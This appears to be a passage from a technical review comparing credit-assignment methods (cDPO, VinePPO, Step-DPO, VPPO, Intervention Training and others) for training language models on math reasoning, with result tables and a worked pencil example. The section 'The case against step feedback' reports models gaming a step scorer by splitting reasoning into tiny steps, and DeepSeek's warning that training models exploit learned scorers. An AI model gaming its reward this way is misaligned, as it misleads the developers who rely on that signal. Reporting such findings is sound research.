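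Suppose the copy trained on right answers gives 68 a probability of 0.8 and 78 a probability of 0.1, while the other copy gives them 0.3 and 0.6. Both copies give the remaining 0.1 to one other number. The score of 78 is then 0.007, so it gets almost the full penalty. A word to which both copies give 0.95 has a score of 0.95 and gets a twentieth of the penalty. This works much like masking the predictable shared text in the rejected answer only, so the net effect on the shared prefix is to raise its probability.

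The estimate can penalize a word just for being unusual, though. Where the two copies agree completely, the score equals the token's probability, so a word with a probability of 0.2 under both copies gets 80% of the full penalty even if it has no effect on the result.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeekMath 7B and reported these average accuracies:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
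|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| SFT | 70.1 | 30.9 |
| DPO, from two starting points | 70.5 and 71.3 | 29.4 and 30.5 |
| DPO with a likelihood term (RPO) | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

On GSM8K, cDPO beat plain DPO by 5.9 to 6.7 points. Adding a likelihood term to DPO gained 4.1 to 4.9 points, about 70% of that improvement, without any information about critical tokens. The curves for Llama 3 8B are consistent with this. Plain DPO lowered the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers, while the other two losses raised it for the chosen answers.

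The remaining 1.8 points may not come from locating errors either. Most of that gain comes from DeepSeekMath, where cDPO leads RPO by 4.0 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 on the two Llama models. Lin and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for cDPO, reasoning that its token weights are smaller than DPO's. But the weights shrink only for rejected answers, so this doubled the push toward the chosen ones. They did not test shuffled or inverted token weights, which would have shown whether it matters which tokens get the penalty.

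*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the term "critical token" differently. It starts from correct answers and marks a token as critical if every plausible alternative leads to a wrong result when the model continues with its most likely tokens. SFT then trains the model on only those tokens. In a correct answer to the pencil problem, 408 would qualify but "That is how many" would not. This method finds tokens where a mistake would make the result wrong, whether or not the model actually makes mistakes there.

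### Values from resampling during training

Training can use much rougher estimates than diagnosis can. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) built resampling into reinforcement learning before the work on critical tokens appeared. It modifies PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which normally trains a second model, the value network, to predict the success probability of a partial answer. VinePPO instead estimates this probability from nine continuations sampled at the end of each reasoning step. Every token in a step gets the same credit, equal to the change in estimated success probability across the step.

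Nine continuations are far too few to locate a mistake in one answer, because each estimate has a standard error of 0.17 when the success probability is 0.5. Unlike the value network's errors, these have no consistent direction, so they average out over many updates. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked both kinds of estimate against 256 continuations per step and found that the network often rated hopeless partial answers as promising and promising ones as hopeless. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training. The check also showed that most steps hardly change the probability of success.

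VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's, but it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that more accurate credit assignment helps. But the evidence only covers steps, because VinePPO gives every token in a step the same value. In the step "17 × 4 = 78", the correct "17 × 4 =" gets the same value as the wrong "78".

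Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, return to a trained value model, but give it up to 31 other answers to the same problem, each with its reward, along with the partial answer. Those answers show roughly what the right result is and what mistakes the answering model tends to make. The value model can then estimate the chance of success at every token without sampling new continuations.

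To check the estimates, Manvi and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of nine positions in 16 answers. Reading the other answers cut the estimation error from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle of an answer and from 0.17 to 0.08 at the beginning. In one wrong solution to a trigonometry problem, the estimated value dropped where the model wrote cos β − sin β = 1/2 instead of 0. In another, it dropped at a wrong formula. Both drops occur at the written mistake, as a one-token correction assumes. But these are selected examples, and critical tokens also sometimes coincide with the marked error.

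The training effects are much larger than those from cDPO. Manvi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 sampled answers and varied λ, a PPO setting that determines how each token's credit is calculated. When λ is near 1, the credit depends mostly on the final outcome, and when λ is 0, it is the change in estimated value at that token.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
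| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| DPO | 14.5 | 73.2 | 82.6 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary values, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| PPO, ordinary values, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 80.4 |
| PPO, in-context values, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 83.5 |
| PPO, in-context values, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 86.9 |

The four PPO runs are more useful to compare with each other than with DPO and GRPO, because both value models were first trained on 32 scored answers per problem that DPO and GRPO didn't use. That extra data explains part of the lead over those two methods. Among the PPO runs, better values made almost no difference at λ = 0.99, and token-level credit from ordinary values hurt performance. Only token-level credit from better values helped, so the gain must come from the values of individual tokens. Manvi and colleagues tested a single small model, kept its value model fixed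 and trained only briefly, so we don't know how far the gain carries over to longer training or larger models.

### Masking parts of the reasoning

Masking needs neither continuations nor a value model. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace one span of the reasoning at a time with filler tokens and measure how much less likely the model's final answer becomes. They test up to ten spans per answer, mostly calculations and sentences. They then train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, giving tokens in the most important span a weight of 4, tokens in the least important span 0.5, and tokens outside any span 1.

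Masking measures which text the final answer depends on, which may not be where the model made its mistake. In the stepwise solution to the pencil problem, masking "17 × 4 = 78" leaves "340 + 78 = 418" in place, so the model can still copy 418. The last calculation would look more important than the actual mistake, because a mistake stands out only when no later text repeats its result.

Even so, the weights helped a little on GSM8K. Khandoga and colleagues ran each condition three times with different random seeds:

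| Weights | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By importance | 84.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Equal | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| Random | 82.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| Inverted | 81.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The gains over equal weights were 0.8 to 1.1 points, but only Qwen2.5-3B's was statistically significant at the end of training (*p* = 0.002, against 0.11 and 0.13 for the others). The controls are more convincing than the size of the gains. Random weights in the same range brought no consistent gain, so uneven weighting doesn't help by itself. Inverted weights, which favor the least important spans, did worst in all three models, whereas inverting meaningless importance scores should have made no difference.

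The inverted run suggests that the weights affected the result, but it doesn't show that locating the mistake did. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important ones, so a rule that gave extra weight to all arithmetic might have worked equally well. None of the four conditions tests such a rule.

### Telling the model that its answer is right or wrong

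Telling a model that its answer is wrong may not help it find the mistake. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) took 400 sampled answers and measured how each token's probability changed when the prompt described the solution as flawless and when the prompt described it as a complete failure. Among tokens that shifted noticeably under both prompts, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. If the model had used the descriptions to judge single tokens, many should have moved in opposite directions.

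The large shifts fell on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly moved. The counts cover all digits, and most digits in a solution are presumably correct, so a shift at the few wrong ones could have gone unnoticed. Still, the method provides no evidence that telling a model it failed makes it treat a number such as 78 as more likely to be wrong.

He and colleagues therefore use the shifts in the opposite way. Their method, CSCR, reduces the GRPO credit of sensitive tokens by up to 20% and spreads the removed credit over the rest of the answer. It beat GRPO by an average of 4.7 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points on Qwen3-4B across five competition benchmarks.

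Their controls limit what we can conclude from this about credit. When they let the direction of the shift decide whether to reward or penalize the most sensitive tokens, training collapsed within about 30 updates, although this reversed the sign for at most 5% of tokens. That is strong evidence against using the shifts to judge whether single tokens are good or bad. Training also collapsed when the maximum cut to sensitive tokens' credit was half or more. Smaller cuts worked best, but raising these tokens' credit by up to 20% also improved on GRPO. Inverting Khandoga and colleagues' weights did harm, whereas mild changes to CSCR's weights helped in both directions, so CSCR's gain can't all come from finding tokens that deserve less credit.

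## Training comparisons: feedback on the first wrong step

Judging every token takes either thousands of continuations or a very good value model. Reasoning steps are more practical to judge because a person, a stronger model or a trained scorer can read one and decide whether it is right. Step-level methods look for the first wrong step in a failed answer and use it to decide where to apply the penalty. They usually beat training on whole answers, though often by only a point or two, and part of that gain is largely unrelated to finding the mistake.

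### Process and outcome supervision in 2022 and 2023

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers (outcome supervision) with feedback on the reasoning (process supervision). The study used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems, and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human labelers.

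For outcome supervision, the model sampled 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right result. For process supervision, it trained on complete solutions written by people. Uesato and colleagues also trained two scorers to help choose among 96 answers at test time. They trained the outcome scorer on labels that marked every step of a solution as right if the final result was right. For the process scorer, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, and that step and all later ones counted as wrong.

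| Training | Choice among 96 answers | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right results | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right results | outcome scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | outcome scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | process scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Outcome supervision produced nearly as many right results, but far more of them rested on faulty steps. This part of the comparison is between training on the model's own solutions and training on human ones, so it measures the value of good examples more than the value of feedback on mistakes. The two scorers are a fairer test because they ranked answers from the same model. The process scorer led by less than a point on both measures, and its trace error could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one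 or both raters had to find a mistake. The outcome scorer's judgments of single steps agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. A model can therefore learn something about where mistakes are from labels that only mark whether the final answer is right.

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on the harder MATH problems. Their labelers marked about 800,000 steps. Choosing from 1,860 solutions to each problem, the process scorer picked one with the right result for 78.2% of problems, and the outcome scorer did so for 72.4%. The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both and replaced the human labelers with a large process scorer. Step labels again worked better. Outcome labels improved when the large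 scorer decided which solutions were correct, instead of a check of the final result. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to solutions that reach the right result by faulty reasoning. They graded the scorers' choices by the final result, so they had no trace error to report.

Neither group trained the answering model on pairs of a wrong step and its correction. That came in 2024.

### A failed solution in five steps

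Suppose a model answers the pencil problem like this:

1. The school has 17 boxes with 24 pencils in each, so the total is 17 × 24.
2. Since 24 = 20 + 4, this equals 17 × 20 + 17 × 4.
3. 17 × 20 = 340.
4. 17 × 4 = 78.
5. 340 + 78 = 418, so the school has bought 418 pencils.

The error is in step 4, where 78 should be 68. Suppose six of eight sampled answers are right, the other two are both this solution, and all steps have the same number of tokens. GRPO with an outcome reward then gives every token of the wrong solution an advantage of −1.73.

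*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) confines the loss to one step. GPT-4 or a person reads the wrong solution and finds the first wrong step, *k*. The model then writes new continuations from the end of step *k* − 1, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right result becomes the chosen step. The loss is the same as in DPO, with the earlier correct steps moved into the prompt. In the example, the chosen step might be "17 × 4 = 68" and the rejected one "17 × 4 = 78". Steps 1 to 3 only provide context, and step 5 is left out.

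Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, use the model to find the first wrong step. The model writes four continuations from the end of each step, and the first step after which all four fail is the "first pit". This is similar to the rule for critical tokens, but it tests steps instead of tokens and uses far fewer continuations. The pit becomes the rejected text, and the chosen text is an entire successful continuation from the step before it.

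Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, keep two whole solutions in the loss and weight their steps. A scorer gives each step a value *r* between 0 and 1, and step *i* of the rejected solution gets the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

For the chosen solution, the exponents are positive, so the steps with the highest scores get the most weight. If the scorer gives 0.8 to each of steps 1 to 3 of the rejected solution and 0.1 to each of steps 4 and 5, then with γ = 0.5 (the value in the experiments) the first three steps each get a weight of 0.17 and the last two each get 0.24. With this γ, no step can weigh more than 1.65 times as much as another in the same solution.

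*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPPO (Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization), a modified version of GRPO. A process reward model scores each step, but VPPO uses the scores only to find the first wrong step, which it takes to be the first one scoring below 0.8. Every token of a right answer starts with a credit of 1. In a wrong answer, the tokens before the first wrong step start with 0.5 and the rest with 0. VPPO then subtracts the group average. In the example, the wrong solutions average 0.3 and the whole group 0.825, which leaves −0.33 for steps 1 to 3 and −0.83 for steps 4 and 5. For models already trained to follow instructions, VPPO also raises any negative credit on the correct steps to zero.

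| Method | Steps 1, 2 and 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Text with a positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward | −1.73 each | −1.73 | −1.73 | the six right answers |
| Step-DPO | 0 | −1 | 0 | a corrected step 4 |
| Self-Explore | 0 | −1 | 0 | a corrected step 4 and all that follows it |
| Full-Step-DPO | −0.17 each | −0.24 | −0.24 | all steps of another, right solution |
| VPPO | −0.33 each, or 0 | −0.83 | −0.83 | the six right answers |

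Only the pattern within a row matters, because the methods use different scales.

In step 5, "340 + 78 = 418" is correct arithmetic once the model has written 78, so penalizing it teaches the model to add wrongly. Hwang and colleagues had a similar problem. When they included the conclusions of wrong solutions in the rejected text, their models began to give final answers that contradicted their own reasoning. They suspect that seeing "The answer is X" in the chosen text and "The answer is Y" in the rejected text confused the model. The two sentences differ only in the number, and the penalized number followed correctly from an earlier mistake. They therefore left the conclusions out of the rejected text.

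### Training on one wrong step

Of all the comparisons with whole-answer DPO, Self-Explore's comes closest to holding data and compute fixed. Both methods started from the same sampled solutions. For DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K, there were 38,618 step-level pairs and 38,872 whole-answer pairs. The full procedure took 41.2 GPU hours with Self-Explore and 38.5 with DPO on Mistral 7B. Hwang and colleagues also tried two intermediate versions on DeepSeekMath:

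| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole right solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| One correct step | First pit | 75.7 | 35.8 |
| Full right continuation | First pit and all later steps | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| Full right continuation | First pit (Self-Explore) | 78.5 | 37.7 |

Self-Explore beat whole-answer DPO by 3.6 and 2.8 points on the two tests. The version that compares one step with one step, as Step-DPO does, gained less than a point on either test, which on GSM8K is within the standard error of about 1.2 points. Isolating the mistake did little by itself, and most of the improvement came from pairing a long chosen text with a short rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen text after the corrected step, with no rejected text to counteract it, so this part works much like the likelihood term in earlier sections. Adding the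 later wrong steps to the rejected text removed part of the gain.

Locating the pit more precisely didn't help either. With four continuations, a correct step from which the model succeeds one time in eight will be labelled a pit 59% of the time. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of continuations from 4 to 32, the average pit on MATH moved from step 1.9 to step 3.1, so many of the early pits were probably false alarms. Yet Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH fell slightly, from 17.5% to 17.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from avoiding steps from which it rarely succeeds, even if they are correct. On that view, the method teaches the model which steps it is likely to succeed from, which is useful but different from teaching it where it went wrong.

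Self-Explore also narrows the range of answers. On MATH, a model trained only on its own correct solutions overtook it once a majority vote used six samples.

Lai and colleagues report that Step-DPO, using 10,000 pairs, raised the MATH accuracy of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 points. They argue that ordinary DPO can't pinpoint errors, because it was worse than Step-DPO at separating preferred from rejected outputs on held-out pairs. That comparison measures whether a model ranks a right text above a wrong one, but doesn't test whether it can locate the mistake.

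Other groups found smaller gains. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested Step-DPO on seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with average gains of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. In *MDPO*, Lin (2025) compared Step-DPO with whole-answer DPO on Qwen2-7B-Instruct and found that Step-DPO scored 0.5 points higher on MATH and 0.2 higher on GSM8K. These figures are close to those in the one-step row of Hwang and colleagues' table.

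### One wrong step or every step

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO discards what the model could learn from the other steps. *CPL* (2024) makes the related argument that pairs built around the first error may be more accurate but explore too little of the space of possible solutions. CPL therefore includes an estimate of each step's advantage (how much the step improves the expected outcome) in the DPO loss. Tree search is a common source of such estimates, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses tree search to label step preferences automatically.

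Xu and colleagues compared the three forms of DPO on four models, with these scores on MATH and GSM8K:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
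| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Full-Step-DPO came first in all eight comparisons, but the data and compute differed. It trained on up to 16 pairs per problem from newly sampled solutions, while Step-DPO used its published set of 10,000 pairs. For two of the models, Xu and colleagues tested the checkpoints that Step-DPO's developers had released. The DPO results for Qwen2 come from a run that failed. Lin's DPO run slightly improved a different 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, so whole-answer training doesn't necessarily cause this failure.

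The results also don't show that precise credit helps, because Full-Step-DPO's weights are nearly equal. An experiment on MetaMath-Mistral-7B that varied γ gives more direct evidence. At γ = 0 all steps weigh the same, and at very high values only one step in each solution counts. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values, which supports using both every step and the scores, though only for one model.

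Xu and colleagues trained the scorer without judging steps individually. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and labeled every step according to whether the whole solution succeeded, as Uesato and colleagues did to train their outcome scorer. Collecting the data took 8.5 GPU hours. Sampling extra continuations from each step to get more accurate labels took far more compute and changed accuracy by only about a point.

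A theorem in *GPO* (2025) makes the dispute look smaller. If step-level DPO ranks each pair of steps by advantage *A*, the change in the chance of success from one step to the next, it has the same best solution as imitating the reference model's steps with the weight exp(*A*/β). Suppose the chance of success stays at 0.75 through steps 1 to 3, drops to 0.05 at step 4, where the mistake occurs, and reaches zero at step 5. With β = 0.1, steps 1 to 3 each have a weight of 1, step 4 has 0.0009 and step 5 has 0.61. Scoring every step this way would therefore concentrate nearly all the correction on step 4. Full-Step-DPO spreads the correction out more because its scores estimate the chance of success, which stays low after a mistake, rather than the change at each step. In GPO's experiments, a version of DPO built on critical steps beat plain DPO by 1 to 7 points.

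### Keeping the correct steps in reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 wrong answers during training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. The correct steps made up 34% of a solution on average. They also took problems from the 2025 AIME that a model had failed 32 times and had it continue from the correct part of each failed answer. The model then solved 8 of these problems, out of 30 in the competition. The continuations gave it up to 1,024 more attempts at each problem, so it might have solved some of them without the correct beginnings.

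VPPO trained on the same questions as GRPO and took about 1.1 times as long per training step. Liu and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that turn step scores into one reward for the whole answer. One mixes the average step score with the outcome, and the other, RTS, uses the fraction of steps before the first error. The table gives the average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Average step score | RTS | VPPO |
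|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO and GRPO use nearly equal compute here, but VPPO also gets information from a step scorer with 7 billion parameters that GRPO doesn't use. The comparison with RTS is more informative because RTS and VPPO both use the position of the first error. RTS, however, gives all tokens in an answer the same credit, and it trailed VPPO by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The two reward formulas differ in other ways too, but this is some of the better evidence that it matters which tokens get the credit. About two-thirds of VPPO's lead over GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a single competition, on which the score rose from 5.4 to 12.9.

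Unlike Self-Explore, VPPO kept the model's answers varied enough to benefit from repeated attempts. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 2.5 to 6.6 points higher with VPPO than with GRPO.

The paper's title slightly overstates what the formula does. In the pencil example, VPPO rewards the correct steps only if at most two of the eight answers are right. With three or more, the group average exceeds 0.5 and the correct steps get a penalty, or zero credit in the version with a floor. The method helps most on hard problems. If all eight answers fail at step 4, GRPO provides no learning signal, but VPPO gives the correct steps +0.2 and the other steps −0.3. For an idealized tree of possible solutions with *H* steps and few correct paths, Liu and colleagues prove that learning from outcome rewards takes at least about 2<sup>*H*</sup>/*H* samples, while learning from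 rewards for correct beginnings takes about *H*.

### Calculation errors and self-correction

Lin separates mistakes in arithmetic from mistakes in reasoning. MDPO uses three sets of pairs: whole solutions, continuations from the point where a step made failure more likely, and calculation errors. For the calculation errors, GPT-4 finds the first miscalculated step, corrects it and continues to the end, and Lin keeps the correction only if the final result is right. A typical pair would be the incorrect "17 × 4 = 78" and the correct "17 × 4 = 68". MDPO uses the SimPO loss, which needs no reference model.

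Lin trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the calculation pairs alone and tested it on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with more difficult numbers:

| Training | GSM-HARD | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 42.6 | 54.6 |
| Step-DPO | 42.9 | 55.1 |
| Calculation pairs | 45.5 | 55.9 |

This is learning in sense (b), since the test problems were new, and it is the closest example in this section to a one-number correction. The comparison with DPO and Step-DPO is loose, though, because Lin made some of the training problems by putting harder numbers into existing ones, as was done to make GSM-HARD, and doesn't say that the DPO and Step-DPO runs had such problems. Practice with large numbers could explain much of the gain. On ordinary GSM8K, adding the calculation pairs to the other two sets raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

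*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* addresses a case that Step-DPO doesn't cover, where the model has already written the mistake. Its method, SFS-DPO, starts with step-level preference training, then adds a second stage in which the prompt includes the wrong step. The chosen text flags the error and gives the corrected step, while the rejected text is what the model wrote next when it didn't correct the error. After "17 × 4 = 78", training would favor "Wait, that is wrong: 17 × 4 = 68" over "340 + 78 = 418". Penalizing the addition in step 5 is more useful here, because the model learns to correct the earlier error at that point instead of learning to add differently. A variant adds an explanation of the error written by GPT-4o.

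Over the seven models, SFS-DPO gained an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, compared with Step-DPO's 0.9 and 0.3. The explanations added about 0.2 more. The second stage adds four passes over 8,416 pairs, and no run in the comparison gives Step-DPO the same amount of extra training. The order of the stages seems to matter. Without the first stage, Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 53.1% on MATH, below its 53.9% before any training.

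Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFS-DPO solved 51.0% of MATH problems and flagged 33% of the wrong steps. Trained with S²R, an earlier method for teaching self-correction, it solved 48.7% and flagged 55%, so the higher accuracy with SFS-DPO did not come from flagging more errors. A model can improve in sense (b) while doing worse in something close to sense (c).

### The case against step feedback

Human labels are expensive, and Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of theirs because some labelers disagreed too often with others or the problem was ambiguous. Automatic labels have made this much less of a problem. Self-Explore found the first wrong steps for 39,000 pairs in 2.7 GPU hours, and *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids the search by generating solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step.

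These labels are noisy. MDPO, for example, treats a step as unreliable if the failure rate after it is even slightly higher than before it, which will often happen by chance. But better labels have so far helped little. In a test with 5,800 pairs for Mistral 7B, whole-answer DPO reached 66.6% on GSM8K, Self-Explore reached 68.5%, and Self-Explore with GPT-4 finding and correcting the mistakes reached 69.1%. Hwang and colleagues think GPT-4's advantage would have been larger if its corrections had been more like Mistral's own text. Lai and colleagues likewise found that Step-DPO works better with corrections from the model itself than with those from people or GPT-4. Errors in single labels may also average out over thousands of pairs, as with VinePPO's rough estimates.

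A stronger objection is that the model can exploit the scorer. When VPPO rewarded all the steps before the first error, the model learned to break its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the mistake. Liu and colleagues stopped this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct text, over a length equal to the prompt's. But under their formula, those tokens get the same penalty as the mistake. In the pencil solution, they would probably include step 3 and much of step 2, both of which are correct.

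DeepSeek reported similar trouble in 2025, when it listed process reward models among the unsuccessful attempts in developing its R1 model. It had difficulty defining a step in general reasoning and deciding whether a step is right. It also warned that a model in training will exploit a learned scorer, which developers then have to retrain. DeepSeek still considered such scorers useful for ranking finished answers. VPPO partly addresses this criticism by using the scorer only to find the first error, which is easier to check than a score for every step. It doesn't solve the problem of defining a step. It tells the model to number its steps, and the model exploited that numbering.

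The most basic objection is that outcome rewards may not treat correct steps as badly as the table suggests. Over many samples, rewards from correct answers partly cancel the penalties on shared steps, and they cancel them completely on an opening that all eight answers to the pencil problem share. The net push on a step depends on whether answers that contain it succeed more or less often than the rest. Suppose only five of the eight answers split 24 into 20 and 4, and three of those are right. Their success rate is 60%, the group's is 75%, and the net push on that correct step is −1.73. Discouraging the step needn't be a mistake, since the model may do better with a method it finishes more reliably.

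Cancellation, however, only removes the penalty on a good beginning without rewarding it, which Liu and colleagues call a gradient conflict. It also depends on similar wording across answers and can't help when every answer fails. It has even less opportunity to work in DPO on a fixed set of pairs, because the model doesn't keep sampling new answers. VPPO's lead of 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO suggests that cancellation alone isn't enough in ordinary training. Giving GRPO 10% more samples would equalize the two methods' running time but is unlikely to close that gap.

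## Training comparisons: writing the correction into the model's own answer

Penalizing "17 × 4 = 78" makes that line less likely but doesn't determine what the model will write instead, which could be the correct 68 or another wrong number. Step-DPO can supply a correct step only for problems the model sometimes solves, and VPPO supplies none. A third approach keeps the model's own text up to the mistake and trains the model on the correct continuation. In the pencil solution, the kept text would end at "17 × 4 =" and the training target would be 68.

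### A replacement step from a reference solution

In *InT* (short for Intervention Training), the model in training writes the corrections. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gets a competition problem, a reference solution and its own failed attempt, along with the information that the attempt is wrong. It then works through three tasks:

1. It checks every step of the attempt against the reference solution.
2. It picks the first critical error, which is a factual or logical error that no later step takes back.
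3. It writes one new step to go in place of the error, without giving away the final answer.

The method assumes that comparing two solutions is easier than producing a correct one. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to identify where its attempt departs from a correct solution.

The main test used 334 olympiad problems that the model had failed 128 times each. The model continued from several starting points:

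| Text the model continues from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Its attempt up to the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Its attempt including the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Attempt up to the error, plus a new step written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
| Attempt up to the error, plus a new step written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |
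| The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model writing the new step | 2.87% | 101 |

(The paper gives 32 continuations per problem, but solving 29 problems takes at least 29 successes, or 0.27% of that many attempts. The percentages in the first three rows fit about 128 continuations.)

The replacement step raised the success rate 22-fold. Deleting the wrong step without replacing it barely helped, so on these problems locating the error was of little use without knowing what to write there. Location mattered more in an earlier experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for the errors of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on somewhat easier problems. Restarting just before the error raised the success rate from 0.97% to 2.37%, and adding Gemini's replacement step raised it to 3.72%, so the location alone accounted for about half of the gain. The results may differ because Gemini finds first errors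 more reliably than a small model checking its own work, or because a second try helps more on easier problems.

Without the reference solution, the new steps raised success to only 0.17%, so most of the benefit came from information in the reference. A sample in the appendix shows how that information reaches the new steps. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in a certain kind of sequence, and the answer is 2,026. The replacement step never mentions 2,026, but it describes a sequence with exactly *k* + 1 different blocks of length *k*, which corrects the faulty step but also gives a strong hint about the solution. The instructions encourage such hints by asking for a sketch of the next steps.

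The paper also compares replacement steps with ordinary hints, taken from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems, continuations succeeded 2.4% of the time after a hint, 3.1% after a replacement step, and 4.6% after both. However, the comparison puts hints at a disadvantage, because 16 attempts with a hint had already failed on each of these problems.

### Training on the replacement step

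From a pool of about 4,500 hard problems, the developers of Intervention Training kept the 1,076 for which at least one of 32 continuations from the new step succeeded. They then applied SFT to the model's own text before the error and to the new step, and stopped there. If *y<sub>i</sub>* are the steps of the failed attempt, *k* is the first wrong one and *ỹ<sub>k</sub>* is its replacement, the loss is

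$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})-\sum_{i<k}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

The sum in the published formula includes one extra step, which would train the model on its own mistake, but the published algorithm leaves that step out.

Each of these choices mattered in a test on 235 problems:

| Training text | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
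| Own text and new step, filtered by success | 7.7% | 202 |
| The same, without the filter | 5.1% | 196 |
| New step only | 2.9% | 162 |
| Own text, new step and the rest of a successful solution | 2.3% | 111 |

*InT*'s explanation for the third row is that, if training doesn't reinforce the text before the error, the model may start its answer differently next time and never reach the point where the correction applies. The result in the last row is more surprising because the added text is correct. The suggested reason is that copying one full solution narrows what the model tries afterwards.

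After SFT, the model went through 400 steps of GRPO. The first two columns below give the average accuracy of single attempts, and the last two the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 |
| GRPO alone | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 |
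| SFT on rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| Intervention Training, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 |

Most of the nearly 14-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench came from reinforcement learning, since GRPO alone gained 11.8 points. The remaining 2.2 points amount to less than one problem, because the test has only 40 hand-picked problems. The benchmark's other 360 problems were in the pool from which the training set was drawn. Over all four tests, Intervention Training scored 3.0 points higher than GRPO alone. On the training problems it scored 15 points higher (28.8 against 13.5), so the corrections helped far more with the problems they came from than with new ones.

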